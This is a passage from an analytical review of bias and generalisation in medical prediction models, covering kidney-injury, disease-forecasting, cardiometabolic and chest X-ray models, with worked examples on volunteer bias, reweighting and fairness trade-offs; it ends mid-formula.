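The evidence doesn't rule out sample size as an explanation, however. The update added women and Michigan patients at the same time. Men's AUC in Michigan rose by 0.06 and women's by 0.09, so much of the improvement for women may have come from adding Michigan patients of either sex. Updating with the same number of Michigan men would have separated the two effects. The VA result shows only that Michigan women were a poor substitute for more VA women. The VA data covered a single year, and the model was trained on only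 about 60 women with a stage 3 injury. Adding several more years of VA records would be a better test.

A shortage of women could therefore explain some of the gap, but the study can't show how much. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* rules out low sample size as a cause. Cao is more careful and accepts that the small number of events among VA women may have distorted the measurement.

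### Bias, variance and noise

Adding records from a group reduces some kinds of error but not others. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's average error into noise, bias and variance. The difference becomes clear if we imagine training the same kind of model many times, each on a new random sample of patients.

- **Variance** is error that arises because the predictions change from sample to sample.
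- **Bias**, in this technical sense, is error in the average prediction, usually because the model is too simple to fit the group.
- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction from the same inputs would make.

Suppose women with certain test results have a true risk of 20%, and models from three training samples give them 24%, 28% and 32%. The average squared error has these parts:

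| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.1600 |
| Bias | (0.28 − 0.20)² | 0.0064 |
| Variance | Average of 0.04², 0² and 0.04² | 0.0011 |
| Total | | 0.1675 |

A larger sample would bring the three predictions closer together, but they would still centre on 28%. Correcting that requires a more flexible model, such as one that lets a test result affect the predicted risk differently in women than in men. Only a new measurement can reduce the noise, and it may not. When Cao added urine output to a kidney-injury model, the predictions barely improved.

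The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions the terms need adjusting, because an unstable model is sometimes right by chance where the average one is wrong. If the noise differs between groups, even the best possible model will have unequal errors. The only ways to equalize them are to measure additional variables or to make predictions worse for one group, which Chen and colleagues consider hard to justify in medicine.

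To find out whether more records would help, an analyst can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error. The curve usually has the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of records from the group, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor that remains with unlimited data. The floor consists of the noise and any lasting bias. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, two groups can have the same error now but very different prospects:

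| | Error now | Error with four times as many records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records, floor of 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2,500 records, floor of 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Collecting data is worthwhile for the first group but not for the second. The floor is hard to estimate from a limited sample. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) adds that researchers often cannot measure noise or bias directly, because they don't have the best possible model to compare with. Variance is easier to measure, since they can retrain the model on random subsets of the data and see how much the predictions change.

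Chen and colleagues tried the method on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, using a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital. Errors fell in every ethnic group as the training data grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. But group size did not determine accuracy. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they were only 3.4% of the total, compared with 71% for white patients. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%). The gaps were concentrated in certain illnesses. Among cancer patients, for example, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups. Collecting more data on patients with those illnesses, or taking new measurements of them, would be better than collecting more records in general.

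A second test used census data to predict income. The model missed different shares of high earners among men and women, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Training a separate model for each sex made both less accurate, because neither could learn from the other sex's records. A kidney model trained only on female VA patients would probably be less accurate for the same reason.

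### When data from elsewhere hurt

These curves assume that the new records come from the same population as the old ones. If they don't, an update can make the model perform worse on the original population. After the Michigan update, the model's AUC at the VA was lower at every severity.

| Injury predicted, VA patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.820 | 0.818 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.774 | 0.759 |
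| Stage 3 or worse | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Needing dialysis | 0.950 | 0.936 |

The losses are small, and the first is negligible. They also reflect the method, since the ten new trees were trained only on Michigan patients. Training on both sets of patients together might have avoided the harm. Even so, a hospital that adds outside records to make its data more diverse should check that the model still works for its own patients. Similarly, American data stopped improving the German intensive-care models once there were enough local patients to train them on.

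Outside data can be very useful when local records are scarce and the model gives the local records enough weight. In *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023) used brain scans and other information to identify Alzheimer's disease. A neural network trained only on men had an AUC of 0.928 for women, compared with 0.942 for one trained on women. Having no women in the training data reduced performance much less here than having few did in the kidney model, perhaps because the disease changes the brain in much the same way in both sexes. They then combined all the data from one group with 10% of the data from another, weighting the two sources to suit the second group. This often worked as well as training on all of the second group's data, and sometimes better.

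### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

More records do not help when a model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. It affected millions of patients. Black patients were in its data, but at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm used future health costs as a stand-in for health needs, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

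Suppose equally ill patients cost an average of $10,000 a year if they are white and $7,000 if they are Black, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. With perfect cost predictions, the programme would accept the white patients and reject the Black ones. Adding Black patients' records would only make the $7,000 estimate more precise. A subgroup test that compared predicted with actual costs would show that the algorithm was well calibrated for both groups. Researchers can find the fault only by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

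The analysis of bias, variance and noise would not detect this problem either, because all three are errors in predicting the recorded outcome. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude faults in the outcome itself from their method. The kidney model is less prone to this problem because it predicts a change in a blood test rather than a bill, though staff still decide whose blood to test.

Correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

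In June 2026, KFF interviewed Obermeyer about how far the industry has come since the 2019 study (*Is AI (Still) Biased?*). Repeating the study's comparison on the algorithms that health systems use now would give a firmer answer, but it would require access to the scores, the costs and an independent record of each patient's illnesses.

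## A disease forecaster trained on British volunteers and tested in Denmark

Delphi-2M covers more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years, whereas the kidney-injury model predicts one condition over the next 48 hours. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025) trained Delphi-2M on data from volunteers in UK Biobank, the British database also used to test the genetic scores for BMI. They then applied it to 1.93 million people in Denmark, where it ranked people by risk almost as well as in UK Biobank. The result is harder to interpret because the kinds of people and records changed along with the country.

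### How Delphi-2M works

Delphi-2M is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It predicts a person's next diagnosis from their past diagnoses and their age at each one, much as a chatbot predicts the next word fragment from the preceding ones. It also uses sex and broad categories of BMI, smoking and drinking. It can predict any of 1,256 diagnoses, as well as death.

Shmatko and colleagues adapted GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They replaced each item's position in the sequence with the person's age, because the gap between two diagnoses can be a week or twenty years. They also added a prediction of when the next event will happen. For each possible event i, the network produces a rate λᵢ, and the rates determine both what comes next and how soon:

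chance that event j comes next = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

average wait for the next event = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Suppose a 60-year-old has a rate of 0.06 a year for high blood pressure, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.01 for death, and all other rates are zero. The rates add up to 0.10, so the average wait for the next event is ten years, and high blood pressure has a 60% chance of coming first. To simulate a future, a program draws an event and its date at random from these rates, adds them to the person's history and repeats.

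The simulations are more useful for groups than for individuals. When the researchers started them at age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% twenty years later. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time.

### The Danish test

The researchers trained the model on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. For another 100,639, its average AUC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76. This figure is not comparable with the Danish one, because people often receive another diagnosis for the same illness within weeks, and such diagnoses are easier to predict. To compare the two countries, the researchers gave the model each person's history up to a cut-off date, skipped a year and had it predict diagnoses in the year after that. They did not change any parameters for Denmark.

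| | UK Biobank | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 471,057 volunteers | 1.93 million residents aged 50 to 80 |
| Period predicted | July 2021 to July 2022 | 2017 |
| Sources of diagnoses | Hospitals, family doctors, self-reports, cancer and death registers | Hospital and death registers |
| BMI, smoking and alcohol | Available | Missing |
| Average AUC | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Individual diseases varied around the average. Across diseases, the AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.09 in each country, and the correlation between the two countries' AUCs was 0.76. If the changes follow a bell curve, the AUC was lower in Denmark by 0.08 or more for about one disease in six, and higher for more than one in three. Some of this variation is chance, since a disease needed only 25 cases to be included.

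Shmatko and colleagues attribute the lower Danish average only to unspecified differences between the cohorts, but their methods point to some possible causes. The missing lifestyle data probably had little effect, because during training the researchers had randomly moved the dates of these entries by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later, which they accept probably weakened the entries' influence. The British figure may also be slightly too high, because most of the 471,057 people were also in the training data, although training used their earlier diagnoses.

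The difference in record sources may matter more. UK Biobank lacks some sources for some participants, and the model learned to use these gaps in its predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Part of this difference arises because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. The rest reflects how UK Biobank assembled its data, much as the hip-fracture model relied on scanner types. In Denmark nearly all diagnoses come from hospitals, so having a hospital record is less informative, and the predicted rates could be too high. The paper's main text gives no calibration results for Denmark that would show whether they are.

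### Who joins UK Biobank

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that 5.45% took part. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. It was 9% among people over 60 and 3% among those aged 40 to 44.

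The table shows how much healthier participants were than people in a representative survey of England.

| Ages 45 to 54 | Men, UK Biobank | Men, England | Women, UK Biobank | Women, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | 25.6% | 31.5% | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Current smokers | 15% | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Diabetes | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |

Among the British volunteers aged 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower than the national rate for men and 56% lower for women, so a model calibrated on them would probably underestimate the general public's risk of death.

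White people made up 94.6% of UK Biobank participants, compared with 91.3% of Britons of the same age in the 2011 census. The gap is wider when participants are compared with the people invited, because most of the assessment centres were in cities. In the areas and age groups that received invitations, 88.8% of people were white, according to van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*. Other ethnic groups were therefore about half as common among participants as among the people invited. The half a million participants included 236 Bangladeshis, far too few to test predictions of most diseases in that group. DKFZ's *AI model predicts disease risks decades in advance*, a statement from the German cancer research centre that helped develop Delphi-2M, lists the shortage of some ethnic groups among the model's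 limitations and says the model is not ready for clinical use.

The age limits also distort the data. People had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Tom Fitzgerald, one of the developers, told Diagnostics World News (2025) that the model resists "allowing anyone to die before the age of 40". The data on fatal diseases such as cancer are also distorted, because only survivors could volunteer.

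Fry and colleagues argue that an unrepresentative sample can still show correctly how a risk factor relates to a disease if it includes enough people with different levels of the risk factor. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites some support for this from a comparison with 18 studies that had ordinary response rates. The associations between risk factors and disease had the same direction but differed in strength. That may be good enough for finding the causes of a disease, but prediction also requires the correct strength for each association.

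Volunteer data can even reverse the direction of an association. Van Alten and colleagues found that volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, whereas in the census the older group was about 5 percentage points more likely to report it. Presumably, older people in poor health were especially reluctant to volunteer.

### Weighting people by their chance of joining

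Researchers can partly correct for volunteer bias by weighting each participant by 1 divided by their probability of joining. Suppose a study invites 5,000 better-off people and 5,000 poorer people, who join at rates close to those in UK Biobank's least and most deprived areas.

| | Better-off | Poorer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Obese among those invited | 1,000 (20%) | 2,000 (40%) | 3,000 (30%) |
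| Chance of joining | 8% | 3% | |
| Participants | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Obese participants | 80 | 60 | 140 (25%) |
| Weight per participant | 12.5 | 33.3 | |
| Weighted obese participants | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 (30%) |

The study has too few poorer people, so its unweighted data underestimate obesity. Weighting gives the true rate by counting each poorer participant as 33 people and each better-off participant as 12.5. Training a prediction model with the same weights makes an error on a poorer participant count for more.

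The method works here because obese and non-obese people in the same group are equally likely to join. Now suppose that among poorer people, only 1.5% of the obese join, compared with 4% of the others. The study still gets 150 poorer participants, but only 30 are obese. Obesity then appears to affect 20% of each group, and the weighted estimate is 20% instead of 30%. A model trained on these participants would show no link between poverty and obesity, and weighting by income group could not correct it.

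Weights used in practice are based on more than income. Van Alten and colleagues compared UK Biobank with census records of 687,491 people from the areas and age groups that received invitations. They fitted a model, similar to the dataset-membership models described earlier, to predict which dataset a person belongs to from characteristics including age, sex, ethnicity, education, work, housing, region and self-reported health. Weighting raised the share of participants reporting poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure of 9.3%.

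On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in relationships between pairs of yes-or-no traits. This figure somewhat overstates how well the weights work, because they were built from the same traits. When the researchers recalculated the weights for each pair without its two traits, the reduction was 69%, which is probably a better guide to traits the census does not record. The weights also changed results outside the census data. Inactive participants died at 1.34 times the rate of the most active before weighting and 2.03 times after.

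Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The researchers estimated that the weighted data from 491,268 participants gave about as much precision as a representative sample of 157,000. Weights cannot represent people who had no chance of joining, such as those who died before recruitment or lived far from an assessment centre. If the 236 Bangladeshis received larger weights, estimates for Bangladeshis would still be based on only 236 people. Shmatko and colleagues do not mention using participation weights for Delphi-2M.

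### Step counts from three countries

Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, present StepFM, which uses people's step counts to estimate whether they have various conditions. They first trained a network to predict the next hour's steps, using a week of data from each of about 14,000 Americans. This stage needs no health information. They then froze the network and trained a small add-on for each condition.

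In Switzerland, StepFM had a mean AUC of 0.78 on two tasks, compared with 0.68 for the best of four rivals. In Britain, it had a mean AUC of 0.68 on eight tasks, compared with 0.67 for the one rival tested. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model captures behaviour patterns that extend beyond one region or culture.

The datasets are too small to support such a broad conclusion. The Swiss one has 44 people, all with multiple sclerosis. Even if all 44 were test cases and 33 had the condition being predicted, the AUC for a single task would have a margin of error of about ±0.14. The British one has 72 people, and StepFM's lead there comes from one task, anxiety. On the other seven, the rival scored slightly higher on average. The tasks also differed between the two datasets, so the higher Swiss figure doesn't mean that StepFM works better for Swiss people than for British people.

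Unlike Delphi-2M, StepFM was also adapted using local data. Wu and colleagues trained its add-ons on Swiss and British people whose conditions they already knew. The results suggest that American step data are a useful starting point for a local model, but they do not show how a model trained entirely on American data would perform in Europe.

In a larger test within the United States, Wu and colleagues applied the frozen network to 7,455 people from an earlier round of the same national survey, who had worn the sensor on the waist instead of the wrist. For the 19 conditions recorded in both rounds, the mean AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 in the later round, even though the add-ons had been retrained. The cause of the drop is unclear because sensor position, survey year and the amount of training data all differed.

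### From a population survey to a hospital

The setting where data were collected can also affect comparisons between models. Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease about as well as scores that doctors already use, including QRISK3. But that comparison used data from UK Biobank, where Delphi-2M was trained, while QRISK3 was developed from the records of family doctors' patients. *Clinical Prediction Models in Epidemiological Studies* (Parsons, Colopy and colleagues, 2022) uses QRISK3 in UK Biobank as an example of the problems that arise when researchers use a clinical model outside the clinic without validating it again.

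Sicker people can be harder to rank by risk, even within one dataset. In *Development and validation of risk prediction models for multiple cardiovascular diseases*, Rezaee, Putrenko and colleagues (2020) trained models on UK Biobank and tested them on a random fifth of the data. For coronary disease, the C-index (a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen) was 0.79 overall, but 0.64 among participants who already had a related condition, such as diabetes or a past stroke.

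In *CardioMeta*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a model on a change of this kind. They trained it on a US population survey to identify people with diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease. They removed inputs such as blood sugar for diabetes and blood pressure for high blood pressure, to keep the model from relearning the definitions of these conditions, as the obesity models did with BMI. They then applied it to 42,386 patients in MIMIC-IV, the US hospital database from the Dresden comparison. These patients were older than the survey's test group (median age 64, compared with 51), and more of them had cardiovascular disease (35%, compared with 12%).

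| | Survey | Hospital, unchanged model | Hospital, after local tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.812 |
| Brier score | 0.132 | 0.184 | 0.151 |
| Brier score if everyone gets the average risk | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

The AUC fell by 0.093, and further training on hospital patients recovered about 70% of the loss. The true loss may be a little smaller, because the hospital test used only the 24 inputs that both datasets share, and another result in the paper suggests the survey AUC with those inputs was 0.821.

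The fall in AUC is better evidence of a problem than the rise in the Brier score. Hossain and colleagues treat both as signs of deterioration, but the rise in the Brier score is misleading because Brier scores tend to be higher when a condition affects closer to half of the people. The last row of the table accounts for this, using how common each condition was. Even before tuning, the model's score was 15% better in the survey and 20% better in the hospital than the score from giving everyone the average risk.

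The researchers attribute the decline to older, sicker patients and to differences in how the two datasets define disease. The survey used standard questions and examinations, while the hospital labels depended largely on what staff recorded. Hospital records also had more missing values (a median of 22%, against 9% in the survey). CardioMeta's AUC fell several times as much within the United States as Delphi-2M's did between Britain and Denmark. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but switching from survey to hospital data can affect performance as much as moving to another country.

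### Why success in Denmark may not extend to poorer countries

Other evidence suggests that patterns of disease are similar across rich European countries. In *Generalizing Multimorbidity Models Across Countries*, Einsiedler, Ledebur and colleagues (2025) used national health data from Austria and Denmark to group diseases that tend to occur together. The two countries' groupings were nearly identical, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is encouraging because the two countries organize health care quite differently. However, similar groupings do not guarantee accurate predictions for individuals, and the result may not extend to countries that lack the long-running, detailed medical records Austria and Denmark have.

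Denmark's registers cover the whole population, so the test data do not depend on who volunteers. They do not make up for the ethnic groups missing from the training data. Peter Bannister, a health-technology specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI model is capable of predicting the risk of a thousand* (2025), points out that the British and Danish datasets are both biased by age, ethnicity and the outcomes of existing health care.

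Delphi-2M could be much less accurate where many diseases go undiagnosed. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes in each of two countries, and doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in one and 40% in the other. In the first country, 92 of every 100 people have no diabetes diagnosis, and 2 of those 92 (2.2%) have the disease. In the second, 96 have no diagnosis, and 6 of them (6.3%) have the disease. A model trained in the first country would underestimate the chance of undiagnosed diabetes in the second by a factor of nearly three, and would probably also underestimate the risk of complications such as kidney disease. Good results in Denmark, Austria or Switzerland would not reveal this error.

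## Chest X-ray models that miss more disease in some groups

Missed diagnoses can also distort a model within a single hospital. Models that read chest X-rays learn from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, their mistakes enter the training data. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained such models on each of three public American datasets and on all three combined (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). Software had labelled each X-ray with the diseases mentioned in its report, or with "no finding" if the report mentioned none.

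The researchers measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels "no finding". If a hospital used the model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

| Dataset | X-rays | Average AUC | Sex with more missed disease | Age group with most missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 371,858 | 0.834 | Women | Under 20 |
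| CheXpert, Stanford | 223,648 | 0.805 | Women | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14, Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.835 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | 707,626 | 0.859 | Women | Under 20 |

The Bethesda hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and its result for people over 80 is based on 37 X-rays. In Boston, the model also missed more disease in Black and Hispanic patients and in those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers had data on race and insurance only for patients at the Boston hospital who had been in intensive care, so these findings leave out about 100,000 of its X-rays.

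The model often missed disease at even higher rates in people who belonged to two of these groups. The rate was higher in Hispanic women than in white women, and highest in under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. A shortage of data cannot fully explain these gaps, because women made up 48% of the Boston X-rays, compared with 6% of the patients in the veterans' kidney data.

Newer kinds of model have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images together with text. On the Boston X-rays, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

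### How much disease frequency can explain

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that such gaps can arise without any fault in the model. The share of healthy people differs between groups, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one decision threshold for everyone. In the Stanford data, for example, 21% of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 9% of those over 40.

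Because these figures are so far apart, the conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration, described earlier, is large. For a model that gives only a yes-or-no answer, calibration by group means that "no finding" is wrong equally often in each group. The table shows the results of applying two hypothetical models to 1,000 women of each age. Both models correctly classify 70% of the healthy women.

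| | Equal error rates, over 40 | Equal error rates, under 40 | Equal calibration, over 40 | Equal calibration, under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill women | 910 | 790 | 910 | 790 |
| Healthy women | 90 | 210 | 90 | 210 |
| Ill but labelled healthy | 91 (10%) | 79 (10%) | 63 (7%) | 147 (19%) |
| Healthy and labelled healthy | 63 | 147 | 63 | 147 |
| "No finding" labels that are wrong | 59% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

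The first model misses 10% of ill women at any age, but its "no finding" is much less trustworthy for an older woman. The second model's "no finding" is equally trustworthy at both ages, but it misses 2.7 times as large a share of the ill younger women. In general, let m be the share of ill people labelled healthy, r the share of healthy people labelled healthy, h the share of the group who are healthy and w the share of "no finding" labels that are wrong. Then

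m / r = w / (1 − w) × h / (1 − h)

If h differs between two groups, m, r and w cannot all be the same in both unless the model never misses a case.

The real models seem to fall between these two extremes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that a "no finding" label was wrong less often for women and younger people, even though the models missed more of the disease in those groups. Differences in disease frequency could produce this pattern, and they could also produce a racial gap. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 and 15% of white women under 40 had no finding. With equal calibration and the same r, a model would miss disease about 1.3 times as often in Black women over 40 as in white women of that age, and about 1.5 times as often among women under 40.

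Age could also contribute to the racial gap if the Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, because part of the gap between races would then be a gap between ages. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) call for tests of bias to allow for confounding factors, meaning other differences between the groups.

### Mistakes in the labels

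Bernhardt and colleagues also object that the test data contain the same mistakes as the training data, because both come from a random split. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women are ill and doctors overlooked 60 of them, so the records show 240 ill and 760 healthy. A model that reproduces the records exactly would have a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero, though it misses 60 of the 300 ill women (20%). A model that diagnoses everyone correctly would score worse, because it would appear to raise false alarms for 60 of the 760 women recorded as healthy (8%).

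The software that reads the reports adds its own errors. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' annotations, the "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism in the original paper. They accept that their labels may contain doctors' biases and warn that a model could amplify those biases. They also argue that a higher underdiagnosis rate harms a group even if the cause is a difference in disease frequency, because its members still go without care. They point out that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, whereas a model that was simply less accurate for these groups would make more errors of both kinds.

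The study's argument about harm is sound, but the pattern of errors doesn't establish their cause. Applying the same threshold to groups with different disease frequencies also produces more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the healthier group. The study is therefore good evidence that the models missed more recorded disease in certain groups, but weak evidence that they amplified doctors' bias. A test set with independently confirmed diagnoses would help to distinguish between these explanations. The remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues say new thresholds or reweighted training data can correct for differences in disease frequency, whereas doctors' mistakes require new labels.

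### Measuring what a model encodes about the patient

Neural networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from an X-ray far more accurately than radiologists can. A disease model might use these traits as a shortcut, for example by treating signs of youth as evidence of health. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how much models encode these traits, and whether removing them makes the models fairer, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

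A network of this kind converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then calculates the probability of disease from them. Yang and colleagues trained each network on the Boston X-rays to detect either fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or no finding. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's age group, sex or race from the features alone. The regression's AUC measures how well the features predict the trait.

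The features contained a lot of information about every trait, and the rate of missed disease differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded a trait more strongly also tended to have larger gaps in missed disease, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the collapsed-lung task. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the encoding caused the gaps, because a network can encode a trait without using it to predict disease.

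### Corrections that worked at the home hospital

The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, with five alternatives:

- **ReSample** draws training images so that small groups appear more often.
- **GroupDRO** concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest error.
- **DANN** trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the features, and trains the main network to make that guess fail.
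- **CDANN** is a version of DANN that takes the diagnosis into account, so groups may still differ in how common the disease is.
- **MA** averages the network's parameters over the course of training and pays no attention to groups.

They trained 3,456 models, one for each combination of four diagnoses, four traits (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six methods, twelve settings and three random starts.

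The corrections often worked on new patients from Boston. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two of the corrections, GroupDRO and DANN, could close this gap with little change in the AUC. Similar corrections worked on photographs of skin lesions and images of the retina.

In the "no finding" task, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. This is the same conflict as in the example of the younger and older women, and a better training method cannot remove it. Some of the fairer models also had lower F1 scores.

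### Why the fairness did not transfer

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere too, but a model can keep its rank and still lose accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity at new sites.

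Fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the researchers checked whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs and age, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were strongly correlated, at 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were between 0 and 0.5.

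A gap changes whenever a move affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

Yang and colleagues give the example of a "no finding" model trained at Stanford. Its underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

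Training a model for fairness at one hospital controls only the gap in error rates between groups at that hospital. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs partly by the drains that doctors insert to treat them. If the first hospital takes most X-rays of both men and women after inserting the drain, the model may have equal error rates for the two sexes. At a second hospital that X-rays women before treatment more often than men, the model would miss collapsed lungs more often in women, and the first hospital's data could not reveal that gap.

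Because a model's fairness at one hospital was a poor guide to its fairness elsewhere, the researchers tested eight rules for choosing which model to use at other hospitals. They compared the rules in 42 tests, considering only models with nearly the best AUC in Boston. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the demographic trait led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps on average.

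This advice is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference between two of the rules, apparently from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the 42 results. Drawing more resamples makes such a p-value smaller without adding any information. Of the outside datasets, only Stanford's includes race, so only 8 of the 42 results involve race, all from one American hospital. The researchers also seem to have chosen a new decision threshold for each dataset, which a hospital could do only if it had its own labelled X-rays.

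Removing a trait can also make a model less accurate when the trait affects the disease, as sex affects the risk of breast cancer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model should rely on such a trait only as much as the trait's true effect on the disease justifies.

### Equal errors or fewer errors for the worst-served group

A hospital can make error rates equal by increasing errors in the group with the lower rate, which researchers call levelling down. The table compares this with a change that helps everyone but leaves a gap between groups.

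| | Disease missed in men | Disease missed in women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Levelled down | 20% | 20% | None |
| Better model | 7% | 16% | 9 points |

Levelling down removes the gap without helping any woman, and it harms men. The better model is preferable for both sexes, but choosing by the gap alone would favour the levelled-down one. It makes more sense to judge a model by its results for the worst-served group, provided that the improvement doesn't come with much worse results for the other groups. In Boston, the corrections still worked when Yang and colleagues judged the models by the lowest AUC in any group.

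This standard has weaknesses too. The worst-served group may have disease that is harder to see on an X-ray, in which case more training will not help much. A small group's score may also be low by chance.

Another option is to keep the model and use a different threshold for each group. This doesn't change the predicted risks or their calibration, and it can reduce missed disease in the worst-served group, but it causes more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a model that sorts X-rays into a queue, since a false alarm mostly takes up a doctor's time. But a woman and a man with the same predicted risk could then get different care. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that people do not always report their race consistently, and that the number of thresholds grows quickly as characteristics are combined. The Boston data divide patients into two sexes, five age groups, six racial groups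 and three types of insurance, which makes 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a reliable threshold.

### Auditing the data before training

The methods so far look for unfairness in a finished model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that examines the dataset beforehand. The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, and its work drew press coverage in July and August 2026.

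The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example of the kind of problem the tool looks for. A dataset combines photographs from a cancer clinic, where staff often place a ruler beside a tumour, with photographs from a general skin clinic. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on a smartphone photograph that has no ruler.

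G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or clinic, two scores. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and *detectability* is how well a program can infer the attribute from the image or record itself. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, defines utility as the amount of information the attribute gives about the label. The standard measure of this is

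information = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

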